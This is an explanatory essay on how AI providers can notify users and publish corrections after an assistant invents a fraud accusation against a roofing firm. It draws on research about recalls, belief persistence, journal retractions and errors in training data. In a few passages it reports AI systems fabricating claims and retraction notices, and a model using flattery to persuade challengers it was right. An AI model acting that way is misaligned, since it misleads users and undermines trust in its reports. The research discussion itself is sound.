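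Homeowners have less to do than the researchers notified in Avenell's trial, who would have had to redo an analysis and get a journal to publish the result. A homeowner can put the roofing firm back on her list in a moment. But the trial suggests that a reply or an opened message is not proof that the correction had any effect.

Product recalls show how ordinary consumers respond to notices. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) measures the correction rate, which is the share of recalled units that firms refund, replace or repair. Registria (2018), which sells product registration services, reports CPSC figures for 2013–16. The rate was 6% when a firm announced a recall only by press release and 50% when it contacted customers by mail, phone or email. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of direct contact, because firms are more likely to know who bought an expensive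 product and buyers are more likely to bother getting one repaired.

Overall recall figures can also overstate the response from consumers. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives a correction rate of 65% across 865 cases, but this includes units still held by manufacturers, distributors and shops. In 34 recalls of children's products examined in Kids In Danger's *KID Recall Reality Report* (2024), firms recovered an average of 46% of all units but only 22% of those that consumers had.

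On the other hand, some people act on a recall without contacting the firm. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, points out that they may throw a cheap product away, and the correction rate doesn't include these cases. An AI provider that counts only clicks would similarly miss a customer who read the correction in a phone alert without opening it.

### Choosing the channel

The provider can put the correction in the original chat, directly below the false answer. The customer then sees which sentence was wrong, and the accusation doesn't reach anyone new. If the correction is in the model's context when she continues the chat, the model is also less likely to repeat the claim. The provider should remove the claim from the assistant's saved memories at the same time. But the customer has little reason to reopen an old chat, so the provider also needs to send her an alert.

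If the system waited to notify a customer until she next asked a related question, the notice would reach her when she was thinking about roofers again. This could work well for medicine doses, because parents tend to ask about them repeatedly. But in the roofing example each customer asked only once, and many won't need a roofer again for years.

Email can reach people who have stopped using the assistant, but it can end up in a spam folder, and a message saying a company has found an error in an old conversation may look like a scam. The provider should therefore show the same notice inside the user's account, where the user can check that it is real. Email also makes it easier for other people in the user's household to see the message.

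Only a general notice, on the assistant's home screen or in the press, can reach people who used the service without an account. A notice correcting the wrong medicine dose is worth publishing because it harms nobody's reputation and could help any parent who sees it. But most people who saw a notice about the roofing firm would be learning of the accusation for the first time.

An alert in the app and an email, both linking to a correction in the original chat, would probably work best for the 173 customers. If 40% of them opened the notice, that would be 69 people, or 29% of the 240 who received the claim. The 40% is invented and may be too high. When Facebook directed more than 2 billion people to official information about Covid-19, just over 350 million (about 17%) clicked through, although most of those messages didn't concern anything the user had done.

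At this stage, getting people to open the notice matters more than finding the remaining recipients. If the provider had identified all 240 and 40% had opened the notice, 96 people would have seen it. If 60% of the original 173 opened it, 104 would see it. A reminder would also help. If 20% of the 104 customers who ignored the first message opened a second, another 21 would learn that the claim was false.

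The provider could instead write to all 3,000 customers, if it knew who they were. If 40% opened the message, it would reach 96 people who had received the false claim, 27 more than the targeted notice. Another 1,104 people would learn of a fraud allegation that had never appeared in their answers, or about 41 for each extra recipient of the claim reached.

### When a notice does harm

A notice can spread an accusation even when it is sent to the right people. In 2020 Rosen told Newton that a message about a hoax might give it more visibility than it had originally, because a user might have scrolled past the post without taking it in. His objection is weaker for people who asked about a particular firm, but it still applies to some of them, since a customer who wanted a price may have skipped the sentence about fraud, and another may have read it and not believed it.

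The provider can at least avoid notifying people who never received the claim by checking matches manually. Its search produced 195 matches, of which 22 were wrong. If it wrote to all 195 without checking, about nine people would open a notice about an accusation they had never received.

A notice can also reveal what someone asked. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether a local divorce lawyer is any good, and the assistant invents a disciplinary case against him. An email headed "Correction to your question about a divorce lawyer" could appear on a screen her husband can see. The subject line and phone alert should say only that an earlier answer contained an error, and she should have to sign in to read the rest. The provider should be especially careful if she used a temporary chat, since she may have chosen that setting to leave no trace of the question in her account.

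People will ignore notices if they get too many. The European Broadcasting Union audited assistants' answers to news questions and found significant accuracy problems in 20% of them. If providers sent a notice about every such error, someone who asked five news questions a day would get one notice a day on average. Providers could put trivial errors, such as a wrong film date, in a list that users can consult when they like, and send alerts only about claims that could still affect a decision.

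Sending fewer notices creates a different problem, because users may assume that answers without a notice were right. Social Media Today describes an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines led people to rate unmarked headlines as more accurate, even when they were false. A notice should therefore not imply that the provider has checked the rest of the user's chats.

Finally, the provider may be wrong about what is false. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped that May, citing investigations into the origin of the disease. If the roofing firm really had been prosecuted, a false correction could lead customers to hire it, and could be as damaging to them as the original error. The provider should send notices only when it has good evidence, and keep a record of who received them for long enough to correct a mistake.

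### Whether the subject should have a veto

The roofing firm's owner may prefer that the provider notify nobody. She may fear that another message linking her firm with fraud will do more damage than silence, and if she is right, her firm will suffer most of that damage. She also knows her town and her customers better than the provider does.

The people who received a false claim were misled too, so its subject shouldn't have a veto over notifying them. A customer who rejected a good roofer because an AI system invented a prosecution has her own reason to want the truth, and a veto would let the firm decide whether she hears it. Where Article 19 of the GDPR applies, the duty to inform recipients doesn't depend on a request from the subject. Some false claims, such as a wrong medicine dose, have no subject who could be consulted.

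The owner should have more say over a public notice than over private ones. The provider should normally need her agreement to publish a notice naming her firm, because most readers would be hearing the accusation for the first time. Before writing to confirmed recipients, the provider could tell her how many there are, without identifying them, and show her the wording. She might object to a detail that would cause trouble locally, or know that another firm with a similar name really was prosecuted.

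Her objection to private notices should count most when few people could still act on them. If the assistant had given the claim to one person two years ago, and that person had long since hired another roofer, the provider could reasonably send no notice. In the example, some of the 173 customers may still be choosing a roofer, so the provider should write to them even if she objects.

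## What makes a correction change belief

Some of the 69 customers who open the notice will believe it and still avoid the roofing firm. People often keep reasoning from a false claim after accepting its correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments with invented stories, so a provider that uses it to write notices is applying it to different conditions.

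### The warehouse fire

In the standard experiment, people read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report says that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one says that the closet was empty. The psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used the story in 1988, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert made it famous with a 1994 article.

*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) describes an earlier version with 81 students in four groups. One group read the false report without a correction, and another read it with a plain correction. A third read the report and the correction, then learned that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson. The last group read about the rags but never about the paint and gas.

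After ten minutes on another task, the students answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" A scorer who didn't know which group each student was in counted the answers that relied on carelessly stored paint and gas, and separately counted direct mentions of those materials.

| What the students read | Answers relying on the false claim | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
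| False claim, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| False claim, plain correction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| False claim, correction, signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The plain correction made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it could recall it. Adding the arson evidence brought the students' reasoning close to that of people who had never read the claim, but the students still often mentioned the paint and gas.

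The false claim appeared mostly in answers to indirect questions. In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert asked students directly what was responsible for the fire, and only 13% blamed the paint and gas, even though some of the students had never seen a correction. Similarly, a homeowner might say that nobody prosecuted the roofing firm but still refuse to pay it a deposit.

A close replication reproduced this result. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) gave 44 people a French translation of the story and asked them to divide ten points among four possible answers to each question. People who read the false report and its correction favoured the false explanation more than people who read from the start that the closet was empty.

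### Why the claim persists

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. Readers build a mental model of the fire in which the paint and gas account for the explosions and toxic smoke. If they remove the paint and gas, nothing accounts for the smoke, and many people seem to prefer a complete story with a false part to an accurate one with a gap. A correction that mentions arson fills the gap by giving readers another cause.

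The other explanation is that the claim and its correction both stay in memory and compete. A question about smoke quickly brings paint to mind, while remembering the correction takes effort. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) reports that 97% of the readers who still relied on the false report in the 1988 experiment could recall the correction. This doesn't rule out the memory explanation, because remembering a correction when asked about it is easier than thinking of it while answering a different question.

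However, remembering a mention of paint and gas isn't enough to explain why students kept blaming them after the correction. Some of Johnson and Seifert's students read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas. Most remembered this, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers blaming paint and gas for the fire, compared with 3.40 from students who had read about the closet and then the correction.

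Both explanations may be partly right. The first suggests giving people another account of what happened, and the second suggests reminding them of the correction. Across three studies, Kan and colleagues found that corrections with an alternative explanation consistently reduced the influence of the false information. Under some conditions, corrections that also named the false claim eliminated that influence.

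The roofing case is different because a homeowner doesn't need a fraud prosecution to explain her leaking roof. She may still wonder why the assistant mentioned one, since people tend to assume an accusation has some basis.

### How large the effect is

Researchers usually report the effect of a correction as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. In an invented example, homeowners rate their suspicion of the roofing firm from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. The average rating is 20 among those who never received the fraud claim, 60 among those who received only the claim, and 35 among those who also received a correction.

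The correction's effect is (60 − 35)/25, or 1. The claim's remaining effect is (35 − 20)/25, or 0.6. The correction has removed more than half of the suspicion the claim added, but the firm is still worse off than if the assistant had never mentioned fraud.

Confusing these two numbers led to a dispute about whether corrections of scientific misinformation work at all. A 2023 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, concluded that on average they did not (d = 0.11). It reached that figure by giving the remaining effect a minus sign and averaging it with the effect of the correction. In the roofing example, this method would give (1 − 0.6)/2, or 0.2, which makes a useful correction look nearly worthless. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected to this pooling in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*,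 compared it to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds, loses five, and concludes that the diet had no effect.

When Simmons separated the two effects, he got 0.48 for the correction and 0.39 for what remained of the claim. Chan and Albarracin, who did the meta-analysis, defend their method in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), but they agree that corrections help and put the effect at 0.39. If beliefs follow a bell curve, that means about 65% of people who didn't see a correction believed the claim more than the average person who did. The true effect may be smaller, because Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which a correction fails.

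Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure only the influence that misinformation kept after a correction. They report a correlation of −0.05, where zero would mean that corrections had removed the influence entirely. This is equivalent to a d of about 0.1, compared with about 1.5 in the 1994 warehouse experiment. Simmons warns against relying on averages of such different studies, and these figures are too far apart to predict the outcome for one roofing firm. They do suggest that a correction usually helps but often leaves some of the damage.

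### Whether to repeat the accusation

In the data that Simmons reanalysed, most of the measured effects of corrections were reductions in belief in the false claim. Communications advisers have long worried that corrections backfire, meaning that they increase belief in the claim, because repeating a claim to deny it makes it more familiar. But Kan and colleagues cite research in which corrections that explicitly repeated the false claim worked better than those that did not.

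Some guides recommend a "truth sandwich", which states the facts, then the false claim, then the facts again. In two experiments with 1,046 people, *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* compared this with stating the false claim first and then the facts. Both versions were highly effective, and the sandwich was no better. The provider can therefore name the fraud claim in the first sentence, so the customer sees what the message is about.

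What a correction covers seems to matter more. *Fact-Checking* (2020), a meta-analysis of political fact-checks, found that they improved people's beliefs on average (d = 0.29), but worked less well when they refuted only part of a claim or rated it on a scale of truthfulness. A notice calling the fraud claim "partly inaccurate" would have both faults.

Repeating the claim is riskier with people who never received it. Laurent and colleagues describe experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers in which one group read the false report about the closet and then its correction, while another read only the correction, which stated that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. The two groups mentioned the paint and gas equally often. Some people may think of paint on their own when they read about a warehouse fire, but the result is another reason to send notices only to confirmed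 recipients.

### Believing the facts and trusting the firm

The roofing firm's owner cares more about whether customers would hire her than about whether they know the facts. *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to her case. In it, 263 American adults read a news article about an invented fraud, and half of them then read a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it changed what readers had concluded about the character and likely behaviour of the article's subject. A second experiment, with 429 Dutch adults, had the same result with several kinds of correction.

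The researchers think this happens because corrections often don't address these further conclusions. A reader who reads that someone committed fraud may decide that the person is dishonest. She learns from the correction that the evidence was false, but not that the person is honest, so she can accept the whole correction and keep her opinion.

Other experiments have found that reputations can recover. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn’t he?*, showed people 27 short statements about a man called John. One accused him of wrongdoing, such as an affair with his best friend's wife, and a later statement withdrew the accusation. In two of three experiments, John's reputation recovered fully. In the third, where he was accused of kicking his dog in the head, a small effect remained. The combined result of the three experiments was inconclusive. *Does Exonerating an Accused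 Researcher Restore the Researcher’s Credibility?* found in two studies that clearing a scientist of an accusation restored the scientist's credibility.

Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that an accusation may have a lasting effect when it fits what people already believe about a group. They cite a study by Thorson in which a false story linked a political candidate to donations from a convicted felon. After a correction, people still rated the candidate lower, but only if he belonged to the party they opposed. Many homeowners have heard stories about dishonest builders, so fraud may be easier to believe about a roofer than about John, since readers knew nothing about him.

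Negative claims also have a larger initial effect than positive ones. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative claims by similar amounts, but that only the negative claims still had an effect afterwards. An accusation can therefore persist even if its correction works as well as any other. In an invented example, false praise raises a firm's rating by 5 points, a false accusation lowers it by 15, and a correction undoes 5 points of either. The praise then has no remaining effect, but the accusation still lowers the rating by 10 points.

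### When to send the correction, and from whom

A correction works better after people have seen a claim than before. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, tested both timings in two experiments with 657 and 427 people, measuring their attitudes and intentions. Corrections given afterwards worked best, and those given first had no significant effect. Walter and Murphy, in *How to Unring the Bell*, also found that rebuttals were more effective than forewarnings. The notice under a chatbot's text box that AI can make mistakes is vaguer than a warning about a specific claim, so it is unlikely to work better.

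Walter and Tukachinsky found, however, that corrections were less effective when time had passed since the false claim, or when people had encountered the claim several times before the correction. The delay in most of these experiments is only minutes, but some of the roofing firm's customers asked their question three months before the provider began its search. There is little basis for estimating how much harder that makes it to change their minds.

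The benefit of a correction can also fade quickly. In two experiments with 6,983 people, *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects largely faded within two weeks. Reminders made them last significantly longer. The experiments found no lasting "belief echoes", the lingering bad impressions that Thorson had described. A homeowner who reads the notice on Monday and compares quotes three weeks later may therefore need a reminder. The assistant could show her one line about the correction if she asks about roofers again, which would be less intrusive than another email about fraud.

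It also helps if the correction comes from whoever made the false claim, according to Walter and Tukachinsky. Readers could easily dismiss a denial from the roofing firm as self-interested, but the provider gains nothing by admitting an error. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found that people believed a correction more when its source seemed expert and honest. A provider whose product has made up a crime may not seem expert, so it should also show the court records.

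### Errors and corrections from a chatbot

Recent experiments have tested what happens when an AI system makes the false claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them discuss it with a language model. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and told it to argue either for or against the theory.

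When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and the model rebutted its false claims one by one in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, also to below the starting level. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

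These corrections had several advantages over a notice from the roofing firm's provider. They came immediately and in conversation, and they could present general evidence against the conspiracy theory as well as withdraw the false claims. The participants had also agreed to take part and were still paying attention, whereas a customer who gets two paragraphs about an old question may not remember asking it.

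People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. If the same is true of ordinary chatbot errors, the customers most likely to have believed the fraud claim may also be the most willing to accept its correction. But the misleading conversations increased participants' trust in AI, so a user's trust in the system is poor evidence that it has been accurate.

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) compared three sources of a correction. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that discussed their favourite food and then made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, the correction came from Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

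| Source of the correction | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Trust in Drew afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 |

People accepted a retraction from the chatbot, Drew, about as readily as one from an outside source, and the differences in belief were small enough to be due to chance. They trusted Drew more when it corrected itself. Some saw the correction as a sign of honesty, while one person who heard it from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a lie.

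The experiment has no group in which Drew's error went uncorrected, and Sen and Lee did not measure trust before the error, so the results can't show that self-correction preserved trust. They show only that trust ended up higher than with an outside correction. The statistics cover 102 people, about 34 in each group. Mistaken advice about spinach is also very different from a fraud accusation against a local business.

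Drew made only one error, and the effect of repeated corrections on trust in a chatbot is much less clear. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. Evidence that the robot had improved restored trust better. Chatbot users may have had a similar experience, since Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes how a chatbot familiarly apologizes and then makes another error. Customers who got a notice every month might stop using the assistant or simply check its answers more carefully. More checking would be good for a system that is often wrong, even if the provider's surveys recorded it as a loss of trust.

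Axios also reports on a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's answers. The more they objected, the more the model used flattery and other techniques to persuade them it had been right. A customer who reads the correction may well reply "Are you sure?" The provider should test how the assistant responds, because defending the original claim would undo the correction.

Neither experiment tested a message arriving weeks after a chatbot made a false claim about a business. They also did not measure whether anyone hired a firm afterwards, which is the result that matters most to the owner.

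### Two notices for the roofing firm

A provider's lawyers might produce something like this:

> Some information we gave you about [firm] in a recent conversation may have been inaccurate or incomplete. AI can make mistakes, so we recommend checking important information. We apologise for any inconvenience.

A notice based on the research could read:

> On 14 March, this assistant told you that [firm] had faced prosecution for fraud. That is false, and nobody has prosecuted [firm] or its directors. The assistant confused [firm] with another roofing company with a similar name, which was the subject of a newspaper report. We compared their company numbers and searched the court records, and you can see what we found here. If you ruled out [firm] because of our answer, you may want to reconsider it, since people often keep a bad impression of a business even after they learn that an accusation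 was false. We are sorry for the error. We have not checked the rest of the earlier answer, but you can ask your question again to get a new one. You can also tell us if you think this correction is wrong.

The weak notice doesn't identify the error. A customer who remembers the accusation might think the notice is about the firm's prices, and one who has forgotten it won't know what to reconsider. The second notice names the claim, so customers know what to reject. It also states that the claim is false, whereas the weak notice's "may have been inaccurate or incomplete" leaves open the possibility that the firm did face some kind of fraud case.

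The confusion between two companies is the alternative explanation. The laboratory result may not carry over fully, because arson explained the fire in the warehouse story, whereas here the newspaper report explains the accusation. Explaining the error does have some direct support. In VU Amsterdam's *Misinformation leaves lasting impression even after correction* (2026), van Huijstee says her research found that corrections work best when they explain exactly why a claim is false.

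The explanation also has to be true for the customer who reads it. In the test, 2 of the 32 false answers came without a web search. The correction should tell a customer who received such an answer that the assistant had no source for the claim and generated it from patterns in text. If the provider can't tell what happened, it should say so, because an invented explanation would be another false claim.

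The third paragraph of the notice addresses the customer's opinion of the firm. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that telling people in detail about the continued influence effect made them rely less on outdated information. In that study the warning came before the false claim, so a single sentence afterwards may have less effect. The provider doesn't call the firm honest or recommend it in the notice, because it doesn't know the quality of the firm's roofing work.

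The second notice leaves out the reminder that AI can make mistakes, because the customer is already reading about one and a general warning would make the correction sound doubtful. The notice appears in the original chat and refers to "this assistant", because people seem to accept a chatbot's own correction and think better of it for making one. It apologizes in a single sentence, since the customer needs the facts more than an apology.

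Providers could test such notices on real recipients by randomly sending them different versions and asking a few weeks later whether anyone prosecuted the firm and whether they would consider hiring it. The roofing case is too small for this test, because detecting a d of 0.39 four times out of five takes about 100 people in each group and only 69 customers are expected to open the notice. Two versions of a notice would probably differ by less than 0.39, so a provider would have to combine results from many corrections.

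## Publishing corrections that other people and systems will find

Private notices can't reach everyone who needs to know that the fraud claim is false. The provider never identified 67 of the 240 recipients of the claim about the roofing firm, and any of the 240 may have repeated it to a neighbour or pasted it into a forum. A bank that hears the rumour needs somewhere to check it, and so does another company's assistant that retrieves the forum post. Scientific journals have for decades published corrections for this purpose, and researchers have measured what happens afterwards.

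### How a journal retracts a paper

Journals retract a paper when serious error or misconduct makes its findings unreliable. The journal publishes a separate notice and normally leaves the paper online, marked as retracted. The publisher also sends the details to Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. Crossref distributes the Retraction Watch database. Mohasel Arjomandi's *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) counted 62,735 retracted papers in the database in October 2026.

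Publishers have marked retracted papers in many different ways, and some have deleted the record of the paper instead of updating it. To make practice more consistent, 26 people from across the industry spent two years writing guidelines, according to Retraction Watch's *How you can help improve the visibility of retractions* (2024). The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American standards body, published the result as *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024). It is voluntary and asks publishers to:

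- add "RETRACTED:" to the title, with the colon, so that nobody confuses a retracted paper with one about retracted teeth
- put a watermark and the date of retraction on the PDF
- link the paper and the notice to each other, and make the notice free to read
- send machine-readable metadata (details of the retraction that software can process) to the databases and archives that received the paper
- where feasible, inform the people responsible for related work, such as a meta-analysis that includes the paper's data.

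The last two steps work only if somebody else acts on the information. PubMed, an index of biomedical research, flags only 88.8% of the papers in its records that the Retraction Watch database lists as retracted. A doctor who looks up one of the remaining papers on PubMed won't see a retraction flag.

Retractions are also slow, typically coming about 2.4 years after publication, according to Retraction Watch data cited by 文 (2026) in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a Chinese newspaper article on a new report from the US National Academies. Nobody knows how much of that time journals spend deciding what to do, because they don't usually disclose when they learned of a problem, as the report recommends they should. Its proposed timetable, summarised in the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, gives editors 4 weeks to assess a concern and 25 weeks to resolve most cases. By week 12 they should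 have published at least an interim notice or be deciding the outcome. Twelve weeks would take up nearly all of the 90 days in the roofing example.

### What happens after a retraction

Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with other papers from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before the retraction year, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. Two years after the retraction year, they received 0.47 times as many, but still about two citations per paper that year.

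Authors who cite a retracted paper seldom mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages from open-access biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Those data end in 2019. In a 2025 presentation, *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, Caitlin Bakker, who co-chaired the NISO group, still put the figure at about 5%.

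Notorious papers are an exception. Hsiao and Schneider cite a study of citations to Andrew Wakefield's paper connecting the MMR vaccine to autism, which The Lancet partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. The study found that 71.7% of the citations between 2011 and 2018 acknowledged the retraction. Many of the citing authors presumably knew about the scandal without looking up the retraction notice. A correction about a local roofing firm won't get that publicity.

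In *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, Cabanac and Weber-Boer counted 674 biomedical articles in 2005 that cited an already retracted paper, and 13,927 in 2024. That number grew about 21-fold, while the total number of biomedical articles grew less than threefold. Part of the increase must come from there being more retracted papers to cite.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked 397 randomly chosen retracted papers and found that 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. These late citations were unevenly spread, as half of the 397 papers had at most one and a single paper had 637.

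A lack of marking at the source doesn't explain these figures. OpenAlex, the open database that Gracia used, flags 392 of the 397 papers as retracted. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* reviewed 108 retracted studies and found that 93.5% carried a watermark. But an author who cites a retracted paper may have saved the PDF before the journal marked it, or copied the reference from another article. Citations on Wikipedia can also predate a retraction. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) still treats these as a problem, because readers will keep relying on them until somebody updates the page.

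In the RetractoBot trial, emailing researchers who had cited retracted papers had no detectable effect on later citations, so checking papers automatically when somebody uses them may work better. The Feet of Clay Detector already scans reference lists for retracted papers, and its creator has posted public comments on more than 1,700 articles that cite them. The program can do this only because the list of retractions is open and software can read it.

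### Whether chatbots notice

Language models are trained on much of the same literature, including papers that journals have since retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each paper had been retracted. The papers had all attracted a lot of attention online, and their retractions came at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models still described between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. A 2025 study that Thelwall worked on suggested that such models might never take a paper's retraction into account when answering a question related to the paper.

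Even when a model correctly called a paper retracted, its explanation was usually wrong. Across tens of thousands of answers about papers that no journal had withdrawn, the models also falsely reported a retraction 55 times when they had the full text. In one case the model invented an entire retraction notice, including a journal name, a volume number and a finding of plagiarism.

The test set of sound papers accidentally included three retracted ones, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts. Three papers is a very small sample, but the result suggests that models use the label when the text includes it and rarely identify the retraction otherwise.

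Thelwall's models could not search the web. A chatbot that can might find the notice, but it doesn't always. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) describe asking ChatGPT in October 2026 for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT recommended a peer-reviewed study as the most relevant and did not mention that the journal had retracted it in 2017. This single answer doesn't show how often such failures happen.

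### Corrected errors in training data

Gracia tested whether official corrections reach the data that developers use to train models. The European Union corrects its laws by publishing a corrigendum, a notice of what the text should have said, and leaves the original publication unchanged. A 2002 working-time directive required employers to keep records for at least two years, but its French version said one year, and a corrigendum later corrected the error.

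In EurlexResources, a public dataset of EU law, Gracia found 2,082 corrections for which a text search could tell the wrong wording from the right one. The dataset still contained the wrong wording in 1,989 of these cases (95.5%). In a random sample of 100 of those, 46 of the corrections changed something serious, such as a figure or the authority responsible. He also estimated that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers, includes about 12,200 that have been retracted. For 79% of those he sampled, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

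He then wrote 59 questions about serious legal errors and had five open models answer them without any documents. In 57% of the answers, the models gave neither the wrong version nor the correct one. When they did give one, it was the wrong version 45% of the time. A model said it didn't know in only one of the 295 answers.

In a second test, which is more useful for designing a public record, Gracia showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied.

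| What the models saw | Chose the corrected version |
|---|---|
| The two passages | 53.4% |
| The two passages and the name of the law | 53.4% |
| The same, with a date and a label on each passage | 92.9% |

Without labels, the models' accuracy was close to chance, and the four larger ones mostly picked whichever passage came second. Those four were right at least 99% of the time when the passages were labeled, while Mistral 7B, the smallest model, was right 65% of the time. Publishing the right text without a label may therefore achieve little if the wrong text remains beside it, because a model can't tell which one replaced the other.

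The labelled test was easy because the question stated that one passage came from a corrigendum. The labels were also in the question rather than the training data, so nobody knows whether labelling the data would work as well. Gracia also couldn't show that the datasets he examined caused the models' errors. A model trained on a large legal collection that includes EurlexResources preferred the wrong wording no more often than the model it was built from.

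The AI model Claude did all the reading and classifying for the study, and a law student reviewed only a few examples. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool he used and sells related products. He published his data and his failed predictions, which makes the counts easier to check. The main finding about the datasets is also plausible because he found no corrigenda in the parts of EurlexResources he searched.

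He proposes attaching a field to each document that points to its corrigendum or retraction notice, so that people who build datasets could replace, drop or label the document. The EU and Crossref already publish these links in a form that software can use. No comparable source exists for false claims made by AI systems, so a dataset builder who wanted to exclude the fraud allegation against the roofing firm would have nothing to consult.

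### How generated errors come back

An error in generated text can also reappear in later answers. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recalls a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users his made-up claim that he was a champion hot dog eater. A forum post quoting the assistant's fraud claim could accidentally lead a chatbot to repeat it.

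Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated what happens when AI-written articles become source material for more AI-written articles. Four models wrote short news pieces about 12 facts, such as the location of a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars. Their source material kept supplying three false accounts (Houston) for each true one (Washington). After two rounds, Liu split the simulation so that the models in one branch also received the previous round's articles, while those in the other received the same amount of outside material instead.

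| Final-round articles (96 in each branch) | Outside material only | With reused articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Endorsed the false claim | 22 | 14 |

When articles were reused, the share containing the false claim was 7.29 percentage points higher, but the share endorsing it was 8.33 points lower. The writers tended to report the claim as something other people believed, as in "Most community posts place the event in Houston", and the next writer could copy the location from that sentence. The fall in endorsement could be due to chance (95% interval −22.92 to 6.25 points). The rise in the claim's presence is less likely to be (2.08 to 13.54), though it is based on only 12 facts and was scored by language models. Most articles in both branches contained the claim, which is unsurprising when false accounts outnumber true ones three to one.

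So cautious wording doesn't stop the claim about the roofing firm from spreading. An article stating that "some customers have reported a fraud prosecution" accuses nobody directly, but another AI assistant can still use it to repeat the accusation.

Liu also tried removing the false detail from the reused articles, for example by changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". This made almost no difference overall. In one run, 35 of 48 new articles included the claim without rejecting it when the detail was left in, and 36 of 48 did when it was removed. The writers could still find the detail in the rest of their material. Persuading one forum to edit its post would therefore do little for the roofing firm while other copies remained. An explicit statement that the claim is false would at least give later writers a source that contradicts those copies.

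### What providers publish now

The AI providers in the disputes so far have published very little about individual errors. According to James Keene, Google apologized to him privately, and its public explanation for withdrawing Gemma dealt with who had been using the model. OpenAI publishes average error rates for its models, but a bank can't use them to check whether a particular sentence about a roofer is false. Outsiders run the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports, so an error appears there only if a journalist has covered it.

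The US National Academies recently published a better account of a much smaller error. They delayed their report on retractions from 19 to 24 November 2026 because some of its references gave authors' first names incorrectly. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) describes the mistake, explains that the works cited were real, and reports that staff had since verified every citation. Unlike an apology for "any inconvenience", this lets readers see what was wrong and whether it affected the conclusions.

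### What a public record should hold

A generated answer has no page of its own to mark as corrected, so the provider has to create a permanent page for each correction, free to read without an account. The provider can link to that page from copies of the answer that it controls, such as stored chats and shared conversations, but it can't add the link to screenshots.

The entry should state the claim and say that it is false in the same sentence. Retrieval systems often fetch a passage instead of a whole page, so if "this is false" comes two paragraphs after the accusation, they may retrieve only the accusation. Including a company number would help other systems avoid confusing the two roofers again.

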